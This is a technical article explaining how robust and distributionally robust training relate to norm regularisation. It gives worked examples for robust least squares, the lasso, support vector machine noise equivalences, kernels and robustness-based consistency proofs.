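# Robust and distributionally robust training: links to regularisation and certified guarantees

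## Background: training losses, penalties and worst cases

Robust training methods choose a model by its worst loss over a set of altered datasets, whereas ordinary training uses the average loss on the available data. When the alterations apply to the probability distribution behind the data, the method is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Both grew largely out of operations research and control theory, and both address the concern that the data a model is used on may differ from its training data, because measurements contain errors or the population has changed. For some models, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights. Statisticians already used such penalties for other reasons. For other models, the worst-case loss and the penalised loss are only close, or are barely related. Worst-case training can also supply a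 certificate, which is a computable number that provably bounds the loss over a stated range of shifts.

### Average loss and norm penalties

Binary classification with a linear score is the simplest setting. The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where the input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers and the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. A weight vector w assigns each input the score w·x, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The label times the score is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. A loss function ℓ(w; x, y) attaches a cost to each prediction. The support vector machine, a linear classifier that recurs throughout this subject, uses the hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0). It is zero once the margin reaches 1, and below that it grows by one unit for every unit of missing margin. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the w with the lowest average loss on the training data:

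(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Most of the definitions below can be illustrated with a dataset of two training points, 0.5 and 2, both labelled +1. With w fixed at 1, their margins are 0.5 and 2 and their hinge losses are 0.5 and 0, so the average loss is 0.25.

The goal is a low loss on new data, which a low average training loss does not ensure. With many features and few data points, some weight vector will fit chance patterns in the sample as well as its regularities, which is called overfitting. Such a fit often relies on large weights that cancel each other on the training inputs but not on new ones. The standard remedy is to add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training loss, such as λ‖w‖ or λ‖w‖² for some norm and some strength λ. Ridge regression adds the squared Euclidean norm to a squared loss. The lasso adds the sum of the absolute weights instead, and tends to set many weights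 to exactly zero.

The usual justification for these penalties is that they limit the complexity of the model. Another is that they make the model less sensitive to errors in the data. If an input changes by δ, its score changes by w·δ, so small errors have little effect on the score when the weights w are small. Theorems about robust formulations make this second justification precise.

### Three worst-case objectives

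Robust optimisation replaces a probabilistic account of the errors with a set of possible errors, the uncertainty set, and minimises the worst loss over that set. Applied to all the training points jointly, with δᵢ the perturbation of the i-th input and U the uncertainty set, the problem is

min over w of max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) in U of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

A typical U sets a single limit for the whole dataset, for instance that the average size of the perturbations is at most ε. All of the perturbation may then fall on one point. In the two-point example with ε = 0.5, the perturbations can have a total size of 1. The worst case moves the point at 0.5 to −0.5, where its hinge loss is 1.5, and the average loss becomes 0.75.

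Adversarial training gives every point an allowance of its own:

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This is the joint problem with a U that bounds each perturbation separately, so the maximum of the sum becomes a sum of maxima. With ε = 0.5, the two points move to 0 and 1.5, their losses are 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5. This is less than 0.75 because the point at 2 has enough margin that moving it by 0.5 adds no loss. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, proposed this objective for neural networks and showed that earlier methods for training on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) were versions of it. Computing the inner maximum exactly is intractable for a network in general, so they took one gradient step in the input to increase the loss, then one in the weights to reduce it. This takes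 about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

DRO perturbs the distribution. Write Pₙ for the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each training point, and let D measure how far apart two distributions are. The problem is

min over w of sup over Q with D(Q, Pₙ) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(w; x, y)]

where E_Q is the expectation under Q. The set of distributions Q is the ambiguity set, here a ball around the training data, and ρ is its radius, the amount of shift guarded against. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming, the parent of ERM, assumes a known distribution. Robust optimisation assumes no distribution at all, and it is the special case of DRO in which the ambiguity set contains every distribution on some region, since the worst of those puts all its mass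 on the worst point.

### Measuring the size of a change

How much an input change can alter a linear score depends on the norm that measures the change. For a norm ‖·‖ on inputs, the dual norm of w is

‖w‖∗ = max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1 of w·x

the largest change in the score that an input change of size one can cause. Take w = (3, 4) and start from the point (0, 0), where the score is 0. If Euclidean length measures the change, the worst point at distance one is (0.6, 0.8), with score 5, so the dual norm is the Euclidean norm again. If the largest coordinate measures it, the worst point is (1, 1), with score 7, and the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights. An input norm that sums absolute coordinates has the largest absolute weight as its dual, here 4. A choice of penalty is thus also a choice about which input errors count as small.

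The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which it changes as its input moves. The hinge loss falls from 1 to 0 between margins 0 and 1, a rate of 1, and does not change between margins 1 and 2, so its Lipschitz constant in the margin is 1. As a function of the input x, its rate of change is at most ‖w‖∗. With w = (3, 4) and label +1, moving from (0, 0) to (−0.06, −0.08), a Euclidean distance of 0.1, raises the loss from 1 to 1.5, a rate of 5. So if the inputs move by ε on average, the average hinge loss rises by at most ε‖w‖∗. In the two-point example, this bounds the average loss by 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which the joint budget attains, while separate allowances gave only 0.5.

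The Wasserstein distance is the corresponding measure of movement for distributions. A transport plan specifies how much probability mass moves from each place to each other place to turn one distribution into another, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance travelled under any such plan. (Variants average the squared distance, or some other power, and take the matching root.) For example, start from the two training points, each with mass one half, and shift the mass at 0.5 to −0.5. Half the mass travels a distance of 1, so the new distribution lies at Wasserstein distance 0.5 from the old one. Its expected hinge loss is 0.75, which by the Lipschitz argument is the largest that any distribution within that radius can produce. If the data include labels, one must also define a distance between different labels; an infinite distance keeps all labels as they are. The supremum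 over a Wasserstein ball ranges over infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces it to a far smaller problem.

An f-divergence measures how far one distribution reweights another. If Q puts weight qᵢ on the i-th training point, then

D_f(Q, Pₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(n·qᵢ)

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The chi-square divergence has f(t) = ½(t − 1)², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence has f(t) = t log t. (Conventions differ: Kuhn and colleagues leave out the ½ in the chi-square, which doubles every value.) Suppose the weights on the two training points change from one half each to 0.75 on the point at 0.5 and 0.25 on the point at 2. The chi-square divergence is 0.125, the Kullback–Leibler divergence about 0.131, and the expected hinge loss rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Even with all the weight on the harder point, the loss is only 0.5.

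The main practical difference between the two kinds of ball is that a Wasserstein ball contains distributions on unobserved inputs, because mass can move to new places. An f-divergence ball around the training data contains only reweightings of the training points, so its worst-case loss never exceeds the largest loss on a training point. For example, moving the mass at 0.5 to −0.5 gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.5 from the training data, but its chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite because the training data have no mass at −0.5. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits sensor noise, while an f-divergence ball suits changes in the proportions of groups that are all present in the data.

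As Kuhn and colleagues explain, the statement about reweighting holds automatically only when f grows faster than linearly, as it does for chi-square and Kullback–Leibler. Total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its arguments exchanged both assign a finite divergence to mass on unobserved points. Papers that use these divergences often add the restriction to observed points explicitly.

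### How DRO came to use balls around the data

Kuhn and colleagues trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor, a trader who must order stock before demand is known. Scarf assumed that the trader knew only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that did best under the worst distribution with those two moments. For decades most ambiguity sets were of this type. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for errors in the moments themselves, with limits wide enough to include the true distribution at any chosen confidence level. The weakness of moment sets is that very different distributions can share the same moments. Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a variable lies two or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/4, is a worst case over such a set. The distribution that attains this bound puts three quarters of its mass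 at the mean and one eighth at each of two points, two standard deviations either side. For a normal distribution the probability is below 5%. If the data were normal, a large sample would rule out the three-point distribution, but the moment set would still contain it. Around 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, and separately Zizhuo Wang, Peter Glynn and Yinyu Ye, instead used a ball of all distributions within some discrepancy of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. The ball's radius can shrink as data accumulate, so that DRO approaches ordinary optimisation under the true distribution. This early work on balls assumed finitely many outcomes. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, among others, extended the approach to continuous data with Wasserstein balls.

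### Least squares with an uncertain data matrix

The oldest equality between a worst case and a penalty concerns regression, and it predates balls of distributions. Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix A and the n numerical targets in a vector b. Least squares minimises the length of the residual, ‖Aw − b‖. Suppose now that the true matrix is A + D, where the error D is unknown except that its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most r. This is a joint worst case, with the rows of D as the perturbations δᵢ and one budget for all of them. With Euclidean norms throughout,

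max over ‖D‖_F ≤ r of ‖(A + D)w − b‖ = ‖Aw − b‖ + r‖w‖

The proof has two halves. For any allowed D, the triangle inequality gives

‖(A + D)w − b‖ ≤ ‖Aw − b‖ + ‖Dw‖ ≤ ‖Aw − b‖ + r‖w‖

where the last step uses the fact that a matrix of Frobenius norm r stretches no vector by more than a factor r. So the right-hand side is an upper bound. To attain it, let u = (Aw − b)/‖Aw − b‖ be the direction of the residual and take the rank-one matrix

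D = r·u·wᵀ/‖w‖

Its Frobenius norm is exactly r, and Dw = r‖w‖u. The extra error points along the existing residual, and the two lengths add with nothing lost. (If the residual is zero, any unit vector u will do; if w is zero, D has no effect.)

Suppose two data points have residual (3, 0), with weights w = (0, 2) and r = 0.5. The residual has length 3 and ‖w‖ = 2, so the worst case is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The worst D has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, in the row of the badly fitted point and the column of the feature with nonzero weight, and it changes the residual to (4, 0). Putting the 0.5 in the other row would give (3, 1), which has length of only about 3.16. In general, the worst D moves each input parallel to w by an amount proportional to that point's residual, so the points that already fit worst move the most.

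El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, are the usual source for this result. As Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) restate it in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, their version puts the targets b under the same budget as A, which makes the penalty r√(‖w‖² + 1). The same proof works with −1 appended to w, and the worst case in the example rises from 4 to about 4.12. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) independently derived the penalty r‖w‖ in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. They bounded the spectral norm of D, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This gives the same penalty because the worst D has rank one, and the two norms agree for rank-one matrices. They also gave the targets a separate bound, which only adds a constant and so doesn't change the best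 w.

The result is close to ridge regression, but ridge adds squared norms and the formula above adds plain norms. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that whenever the residual and w are both nonzero, the robust solution also solves a ridge problem with strength α = r‖Aw − b‖/‖w‖, a value determined by the data and r. (If the w of the example were the solution, α would be 0.75.) But if r is at least ‖Aᵀb‖/‖b‖, the robust solution is exactly w = 0, which ridge does not produce at any finite strength unless Aᵀb is zero. Bertsimas and Ma (2023) found in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* that the squares do appear if one averages over the errors instead of taking the worst. When D averages to zero, so does the cross term in ‖(A + D)w − b‖², which leaves ‖Aw − b‖² plus the average of ‖Dw‖². For errors spread evenly over a Frobenius ball, that average is a constant times ‖w‖², so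 the objective is exactly that of ridge regression.

### The lasso, and where equality stops

A different uncertainty set gives a different penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, bounded the error feature by feature: the i-th column of D has Euclidean length at most cᵢ, with no joint limit across columns. The worst case is then

‖Aw − b‖ + Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|

which, with equal cᵢ, is the lasso up to a change in the penalty strength, because the textbook lasso squares the residual. The proof is the same as before, with each column pushed along the residual in the direction that the sign of its weight makes harmful. For w = (1.2, 1.6), which again has length 2, and a residual of length 3, column errors of 0.5 give 3 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 4.4. The larger figure reflects a larger set of errors, since every feature can now be wrong by the full amount at once. The model fits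 cases where each feature comes from its own noisy preprocessing step, and it offers an explanation of why the lasso discards features: a feature earns a nonzero weight when it stays useful under every allowed corruption. Xu and colleagues also showed that if some symmetric norm of the list of column lengths is at most r, the penalty is r times the dual of that norm. The Euclidean choice recovers the Frobenius result.

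Robustness and regularisation are equivalent only under certain conditions, which *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) works out. Equality always holds if the uncertainty set is matched to the loss and the penalty, so that it contains exactly those D for which the loss norm of Dw is at most r times the penalty norm of w, for every w. For other sets it can fail. If the loss is the ℓp norm of the residual (the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers) and the same kind of norm with exponent q bounds the entries of D, the worst case equals the loss plus a norm penalty only when p is 1, q or infinity. Otherwise, the penalised problem gives just upper and lower bounds on the robust one. With Euclidean loss and a limit of r on each entry of D, the penalty lies between r and r√n times the sum of absolute weights, where n is the number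 of data points. For 100 data points, these two limits differ by a factor of 10.

The equality for Euclidean loss also fails when each data point has its own allowance, as in adversarial training. In the earlier example, with residual (3, 0), ‖w‖ = 2 and an allowance of 0.5 per row, the worst residual is (4, 1), with length about 4.12, while the matching penalty formula gives 3 + √2, about 4.41. Tuning the strength of the penalty does not always fix the mismatch. Bertsimas and Copenhaver constructed cases in which a solution of the robust problem does not solve the penalised problem at any strength.

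These results all concern a norm of the whole residual vector. A classifier's training loss is an average of separate terms, many of them zero, so the argument by alignment with the residual does not carry over directly. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) nevertheless proved an exact equivalence for the hinge loss.

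## Support vector machines: worst-case noise equals a norm penalty

For support vector machines (SVMs), the linear score has an offset b, so the margin of training point i is yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). Xu and colleagues let noise move the n training inputs by a total of at most c, and proved that the largest possible sum of hinge losses equals the ordinary sum plus c times a norm of w. An SVM minimises a penalised sum of this kind, so it solves a robust problem that has no regulariser. Earlier researchers in robust classification mostly added protection against noise to classifiers that already had a norm penalty, so they did not look for this connection. Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear case independently in 2008.

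### The sets of noise

The uncertainty set has two layers. An atomic uncertainty set N₀ contains the perturbations δ that can affect a single input. It must include zero, and for every weight vector w, the largest value of w·δ over N₀, written s(w), must be finite and equal to the largest value of −w·δ. Noise can then raise a score by as much as it can lower it, so positive and negative points are equally exposed. Balls and ellipsoids centred at zero qualify, and for a ball of radius c, s(w) is c times the dual norm of w. A triangle around zero does not qualify, because it extends further in some directions than in the opposite ones.

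A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set N describes what can happen to all the inputs together. It is any set of joint perturbations (δ₁, …, δₙ) that contains N⁻ and lies inside N⁺, where

N⁻ = all joint perturbations in which one input moves by an element of N₀ and the others stay put

N⁺ = all (α₁δ₁, …, αₙδₙ) with every δᵢ in N₀, every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

Any one point may receive the full atomic noise, but if several points are perturbed, they must divide that allowance among them. Three sets that meet this condition are the plain shared budget, Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c; the set in which only one input moves, by at most c; and the set defined by Σᵢ √(c‖δᵢ‖) ≤ c. The last set still lets one point move by c, but two points that move equally far can move by only c/4 each, compared with c/2 under the plain budget. All three sets have the ball of radius c as their N₀, and the theorem gives them the same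 penalty.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the training data are non-separable, meaning that no w and b give every point a positive margin. Then for every w and b,

max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) in N of Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b), 0) = Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0) + s(w)

This is Theorem 3 in the 2008 preprint and Proposition 4 in the 2009 journal version. (For sets that lack their boundary, the maximum is a supremum.) The two sides are equal at every w and b, so they have the same minimisers, even after the same function of w and b is added to both. Corollary 4 of the preprint applies the theorem to the shared budget. If the perturbations have a total Euclidean length of at most c, the penalty is c‖w‖. If the noise is measured in another norm, the penalty uses the dual norm. Dividing by n shows that an average perturbation of ε = c/n adds ε‖w‖ to the average hinge loss. The Lipschitz argument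 gave this figure as an upper bound, and the theorem shows that the bound is always exact for non-separable data.

The proof fixes w and b and bounds the worst case from both sides.

The lower bound comes from perturbing a single point and leaving the others fixed. Because the data are non-separable, some point t has a margin of zero or less, so its hinge loss is 1 minus its margin. A perturbation from N₀ can lower that margin by s(w), which raises the sum of the losses by the same amount. Since N contains every perturbation of this kind, the worst case over N is at least the right-hand side.

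For the upper bound, take any joint perturbation in N⁺. The margin of point i falls by at most αᵢs(w). The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, because for any number a

max(a + αᵢs(w), 0) ≤ max(a, 0) + αᵢs(w)

Summing over the points, the total rise is at most (α₁ + … + αₙ)s(w) = s(w). Since N lies inside N⁺, the worst case over N is also at most the right-hand side, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

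In robust least squares, the worst error attained its bound by lining up with the whole residual. Here one misclassified point is enough.

Textbook SVMs penalise the squared norm, (λ/2)‖w‖², whereas the theorem produces the plain norm. Xu and colleagues note that the two problems are equivalent up to a change in the penalty strength, because the loss and the norm are both convex. At a nonzero solution w̄ of the squared problem, the penalty has gradient λw̄. The plain penalty c‖w‖ has the same gradient there if c = λ‖w̄‖, so w̄ solves that problem too. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the solution has length 2, then c = 1 and the SVM is protected against a total perturbation of 1. This budget depends on the solution, so it is known only after training.

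### Shared and separate budgets on three points

Suppose w = 1, b = 0 and the data are three points on a line: x = 1 with label +1, x = −1 with label −1, and x = −2 with label +1. No threshold separates the classes, because the point labelled −1 lies between the two labelled +1. The margins are 1, 1 and −2, and the hinge losses are 0, 0 and 3, which sum to 3.

Suppose the points share a budget of 0.5. Moving the misclassified point from −2 to −2.5 raises its loss to 3.5, and the sum becomes 3.5 = 3 + 0.5‖w‖, which matches the theorem. Any division of the budget among the points gives the same sum in this example, such as moving them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in their harmful directions, because no margin exceeds 1 and each point's loss therefore rises by one unit for each unit it moves.

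If every point instead has its own allowance of 0.5, the losses become 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, and the sum is 4.5 = 3 + 3 × 0.5. The extra loss is three times as large because each point adds 0.5. In general, the smallest set of separate allowances that contains a shared budget of c must allow c for each of the n points, because the whole shared budget could go to any one of them. The total allowance is then nc, and the penalty can be as large as nc‖w‖. It reaches this maximum only when all the margins are 1 or less, since a point with a larger margin can move some distance before it adds any loss.

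Splitting the shared budget into three separate allowances of 1/6 would also return the worst case to 3.5, but no single point could then move by more than 1/6. Making separate allowances large enough for one badly corrupted input means assuming that every other input is just as badly corrupted at the same time, each in its most harmful direction. Most robust classifiers before 2008 were based on this assumption. Xu and colleagues cite 2007 experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert in which an ordinary norm-penalised classifier often outperformed such a robust classifier when the noise was neutral rather than adversarial. A shared budget suits neutral noise better, which would explain the result.

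### Why the data must be non-separable

Again with w = 1, b = 0 and a shared budget of 0.5, the points 3 (label +1) and −3 (label −1) both have margin 3. The worst perturbation reduces one margin to 2.5, where the hinge loss is still zero, so the worst-case loss is 0, while the penalised loss is 0.5. The upper bound from the proof still holds, but the lower bound fails because neither margin is small enough for the perturbation to increase the hinge loss.

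The exact size of the gap follows from the convexity of the hinge loss. A convex function on N⁺ is never larger than its largest value on N⁻, so putting the whole budget on one point is always among the worst choices, and the best target is the point with the smallest margin. If that margin exceeds 1 by g, the first g units of movement add no loss, and the worst case is

Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0) + max(s(w) − g, 0)

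For a given w and b, g is zero and the theorem's formula holds with equality as long as at least one point has a margin of 1 or less. Non-separability guarantees such a point for every w and b.

The gap can change the solution as well as the value. In the two-point example with b = 0, the worst-case loss is zero for every w of at least 0.4, since the smallest margin after the perturbation is then 3w − 0.5w = 2.5w ≥ 1. All these weights solve the robust problem. The penalised problem has a single solution, w = 1/3, with value 1/6. Both margins equal 1 there, so the worst-case loss is also 1/6. In general, any nonzero solution of the penalised problem has at least one margin of at most 1, since otherwise shrinking w and b slightly would lower the penalty without increasing the loss. The SVM's value is therefore a correct worst-case loss for its own solution even on separable data, but some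 other classifier may have a smaller worst-case loss. Worst cases over distributions do not need the separability condition, because a tiny share of a point's mass can move a long way.

### Penalties from the shape of the noise

By the theorem, the usual Euclidean penalty corresponds to noise that is equally large in all directions. Noise with a different shape gives a different penalty s(w). Xu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs taken under varying background light. A change in the light alters every pixel a lot, but by nearly the same amount. The matching N₀ contains perturbations δ that have length at most c₁, and length at most c₂ after subtracting their mean over the pixels, where c₂ is much smaller than c₁. The resulting training problem is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem with efficient solvers.

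For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and let c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. The weights (1, 1), which measure total brightness, have a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The weights (1, −1), which measure the contrast between the pixels, have a penalty of about 0.14, because an equal change in the brightness of both pixels cancels out. The Euclidean penalty is about 1.41 for both weight vectors.

Rescaling features to equal variance, a common step before training an SVM, can also be read as an assumption about noise. A spherical penalty on the rescaled features amounts to an ellipsoidal one on the original features, which assumes more noise in features that vary more. When nothing is known about the noise, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The directions and sizes of the differences then indicate which norm to use and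 how strong to make the penalty.

### Setting c from a noise model

Practitioners usually choose the penalty strength c by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If c is a total amount of noise, they can also derive it from what they know about the noise. Xu and colleagues give two ways to do this.

Training an SVM with a norm penalty also approximately solves a chance-constrained problem. Suppose the true perturbations δᵢ follow a known joint distribution, and we want the classifier with the smallest l such that the sum of hinge losses is at most l with probability at least 1 − η. This problem is generally intractable. However, simulation makes it easy to find the smallest number c* such that the total noise Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ is at most c* with probability at least 1 − η. When the total noise is at most c*, the sum of hinge losses is at most the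 ordinary sum plus c*‖w‖. Training an SVM with c = c* therefore minimises an upper bound on l. This argument uses only the upper-bound half of the proof, so it does not depend on separability.

For example, suppose 100 inputs have independent errors with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. The total length averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and stays below about 1.1 with 95% probability. Separate allowances that cover all 100 errors with 95% probability must each be almost 0.02, for a total of about 2. Individual errors are often near their maximum, but all 100 are very unlikely to be near it at once.

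The other, Bayesian way is to put a prior distribution on the total noise c and minimise the worst-case loss averaged over that prior. One might have such a prior when the training set combines several datasets with known noise levels. The worst-case loss is linear in c, so its average is the ordinary loss plus c̄‖w‖, where c̄ is the mean of the prior. In the example with 100 inputs, c̄ = 1. As Xu and colleagues remark, it is quite natural to have a prior on an amount of noise but hard to imagine having one on a regularisation coefficient.

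Both rules combine a random amount of noise with the worst direction for it, but measurement errors rarely all point in the worst direction. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, randomised the direction as well. Each training point becomes a Gaussian cloud, the loss is the expected hinge loss over the cloud, and the worst case is taken only over the cloud's shape, with its total variance limited. This produces a smooth loss that lies slightly above the hinge. On the three-point example, a cloud with standard deviation 0.5 raises the expected loss of each point at margin 1 by about 0.2. It leaves the loss of the misclassified point almost unchanged, because movements in opposite directions cancel. The total loss is about 3.4, compared with 4.5 for worst-case movements of the same size. In Ginodi's experiments, the method classified as well as an SVM, and slightly better in some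 cases.

### Kernels: noise in feature space

SVMs often use a kernel, which gives them curved decision boundaries. A feature map Φ sends each input to a space with many, possibly infinitely many, dimensions, and the SVM is linear in that space. Training needs only the inner products k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which the kernel function k gives without computing Φ.

The theorem also holds with Φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ. If the feature vectors move by a total length of at most c and the data are non-separable in feature space, the worst-case sum of hinge losses equals the ordinary sum plus c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w in feature space. But noise in feature space is hard to interpret, because a perturbed vector Φ(x) + δ need not be the image of any input.

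Lemma 7 of Xu and colleagues relates the two kinds of noise. The squared distance between two feature vectors is

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

Let φ(x) be the feature vector of input x, and let f be a continuous, non-decreasing function with f(0) = 0. If ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² is at most f(‖x − x′‖²) for nearby inputs, then moving an input by δ moves its feature vector by at most √f(‖δ‖²). Any continuous kernel on a bounded region meets this condition. A classifier that tolerates feature-space noise of that size therefore also tolerates the input noise.

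For the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), the squared feature distance between x and x + δ is 2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²), which is at most ‖δ‖²/σ². With σ = 1, an input movement of 0.5 becomes a feature movement of about 0.48. If the inputs move by a total of c, the feature vectors move by a total of at most c/σ, and the sum of hinge losses rises by at most (c/σ)‖w‖. A smaller σ therefore requires a smaller ‖w‖ to keep the same bound.

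With a Gaussian kernel, this is only an upper bound, for two reasons. The first is that any set of distinct training points is separable in the kernel's feature space, whatever their labels, so the theorem's condition never holds. The penalised loss then bounds the worst-case loss from above, as with the two points at 3 and −3, and the two problems can have different solutions.

The second reason is that input noise reaches only a small part of the feature-space ball. A theorem in the appendix of the original paper claimed otherwise. It stated that, for kernels depending only on distance, the worst score under input noise of size c equals the worst score under a matching amount of feature noise. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, refuted it with a counterexample. With a Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x), the score at x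 is k(x, x) = 1. Moving the input cannot raise this score, because the kernel never exceeds 1, but perturbing the feature vector along w can. For σ = 1 and c = 0.5, a perturbation of the matching size raises the score to about 1.48. The proof wrongly assumed that feature vectors of inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space, whereas they all have length 1. Xu and colleagues did not use the theorem elsewhere, so the error does not affect their other results.

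### The consistency proof

Xu and colleagues also applied their result to the standard setting of learning theory, in which training and test points are drawn independently from one unknown distribution and there is no noise. A classifier is consistent if its error rate approaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, as the training set grows. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, had already proved that SVMs are consistent. Xu and colleagues' proof follows the same plan but treats the test points as perturbed copies of the training points.

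Draw n training points and n test points from the same distribution, with inputs in a bounded region. Fix a distance c, and pair a test point with a training point if they have the same label and lie within c of each other, using each point at most once. To see how many pairs there are, cut the region into cubes with sides of c/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so that no two points in a cube are more than c apart. With one copy of each cube for each label, this makes some finite number T of cells. A training point and a test point in the same cell can form a pair. Both samples come from the same distribution, so for large n each cell contains nearly equal numbers of the two. A standard concentration inequality for counts bounds the probability that a fraction λ or more of the test points remain unpaired by

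2^(T+1) · exp(−nλ²/8)

For fixed c and λ this tends to zero, and fast enough that the unpaired fraction, γ, converges to zero with probability one.

Each paired test point is a training point that has moved by at most c, so its hinge loss is at most the training point's hinge loss plus c‖w‖. Each unpaired test point adds at most one error. Since the hinge loss is never smaller than the error count, the test error rate is at most

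(1/n) Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0) + c‖w‖ + γ

for every w and b at once. The same bound holds for the expected error under the distribution, with a slightly different γ that also vanishes. Apart from γ, it is the SVM objective, so the SVM minimises an upper bound on its own test error.

An infinite-dimensional feature space would have infinitely many cells to count, so Xu and colleagues divide the input space instead. They make the cells small enough that, by Lemma 7, any two points in the same cell have feature vectors within c of each other.

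The bound still contains c‖w‖, so c must shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. The all-zero classifier has an objective value of 1, so the SVM's solution has ‖w‖ ≤ 1/c, and a small c allows large weights and large hinge losses at the unpaired points. The unpaired fraction must therefore vanish faster than c. The other steps come from Steinwart's argument. The expected penalised loss has a minimiser, this minimiser's loss approaches the smallest possible hinge loss as c goes to zero, and a classifier with nearly the smallest hinge loss has nearly the smallest error rate. These steps require a universal kernel, one that can approximate every continuous function. Under these conditions, the kernel SVM is consistent for every distribution on the region.

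Consistency fails without Lemma 7's smoothness condition. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 when x = x′ and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can make its training error arbitrarily small, but every new input has an inner product of zero with all the training points. The prediction is then the sign of b, and the test error can stay at 50%. Even the smallest change to an input moves its feature vector by √2, so robustness in feature space gives no protection in input space.

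### Robustness or complexity?

Xu and colleagues concluded from this proof that robustness is "the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The older explanation is based on model complexity. Only a limited number of small-norm linear classifiers differ much from each other, so a moderately large sample gives reliable error estimates for all of them at once. Stability could also explain it, since removing one training point changes an SVM's solution very little, and this property also implies good generalisation.

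The proof shows that one can derive consistency without measuring the complexity of the set of classifiers or the stability of the algorithm. It is enough that the classifier is robust to small movements of the inputs and that large samples from the same distribution resemble each other. The proof uses only an upper bound, not the exact equivalence between the SVM and a robust problem. This bound, that moving an input by c raises the hinge loss by at most c‖w‖, is just the Lipschitz property of the loss. In the older explanation, a small ‖w‖ also makes the set of classifiers simple. Because the penalty controls both robustness and complexity, a second proof of Steinwart's conclusion cannot show which of them is responsible.

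The robustness and complexity accounts both predict poor generalisation for the kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise, so its failure to generalise does not favour either account. The robustness account predicts it because robustness in input space fails with this kernel. The complexity account predicts it because the n training points are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space, and a weight vector that gives them all a margin of 1 has length √n. With a norm that grows this fast with the sample size, the complexity bounds give no useful guarantee.

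The two accounts differ much more in the sample sizes they require. The pairing argument depends on the richness of the input space, measured by the number of cells T, instead of the richness of the set of classifiers. For inputs in a unit square and c = 0.1, there are 450 cells, and the probability bound for λ = 0.1 is vacuous until n reaches about 250,000. In ten dimensions there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ cells and n would have to exceed 10¹⁸, although SVMs work well on far smaller samples with far more features.

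Complexity bounds for SVMs avoid this problem and handle sample size much better, because they depend on the margin instead of the dimension. If w has length 1, all inputs lie within distance R of the origin and the training points have margin γ, the bounds depend on the ratio γ/R and the sample size. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) gave upper and lower bounds that match when every training point has the stated margin. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proved a bound that is also asymptotically tight in the fraction of points that have the margin. The lower bounds show that the margin alone cannot support a substantially better guarantee over all distributions.

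Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the pairing idea into a bound for finite samples. They call an algorithm (K, ε)-robust if one can divide the data space into K cells, fixed in advance, such that the trained model's loss at any point differs by at most ε from its loss at a training point in the same cell. For a loss between 0 and 1, the training and test losses then differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

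ε + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

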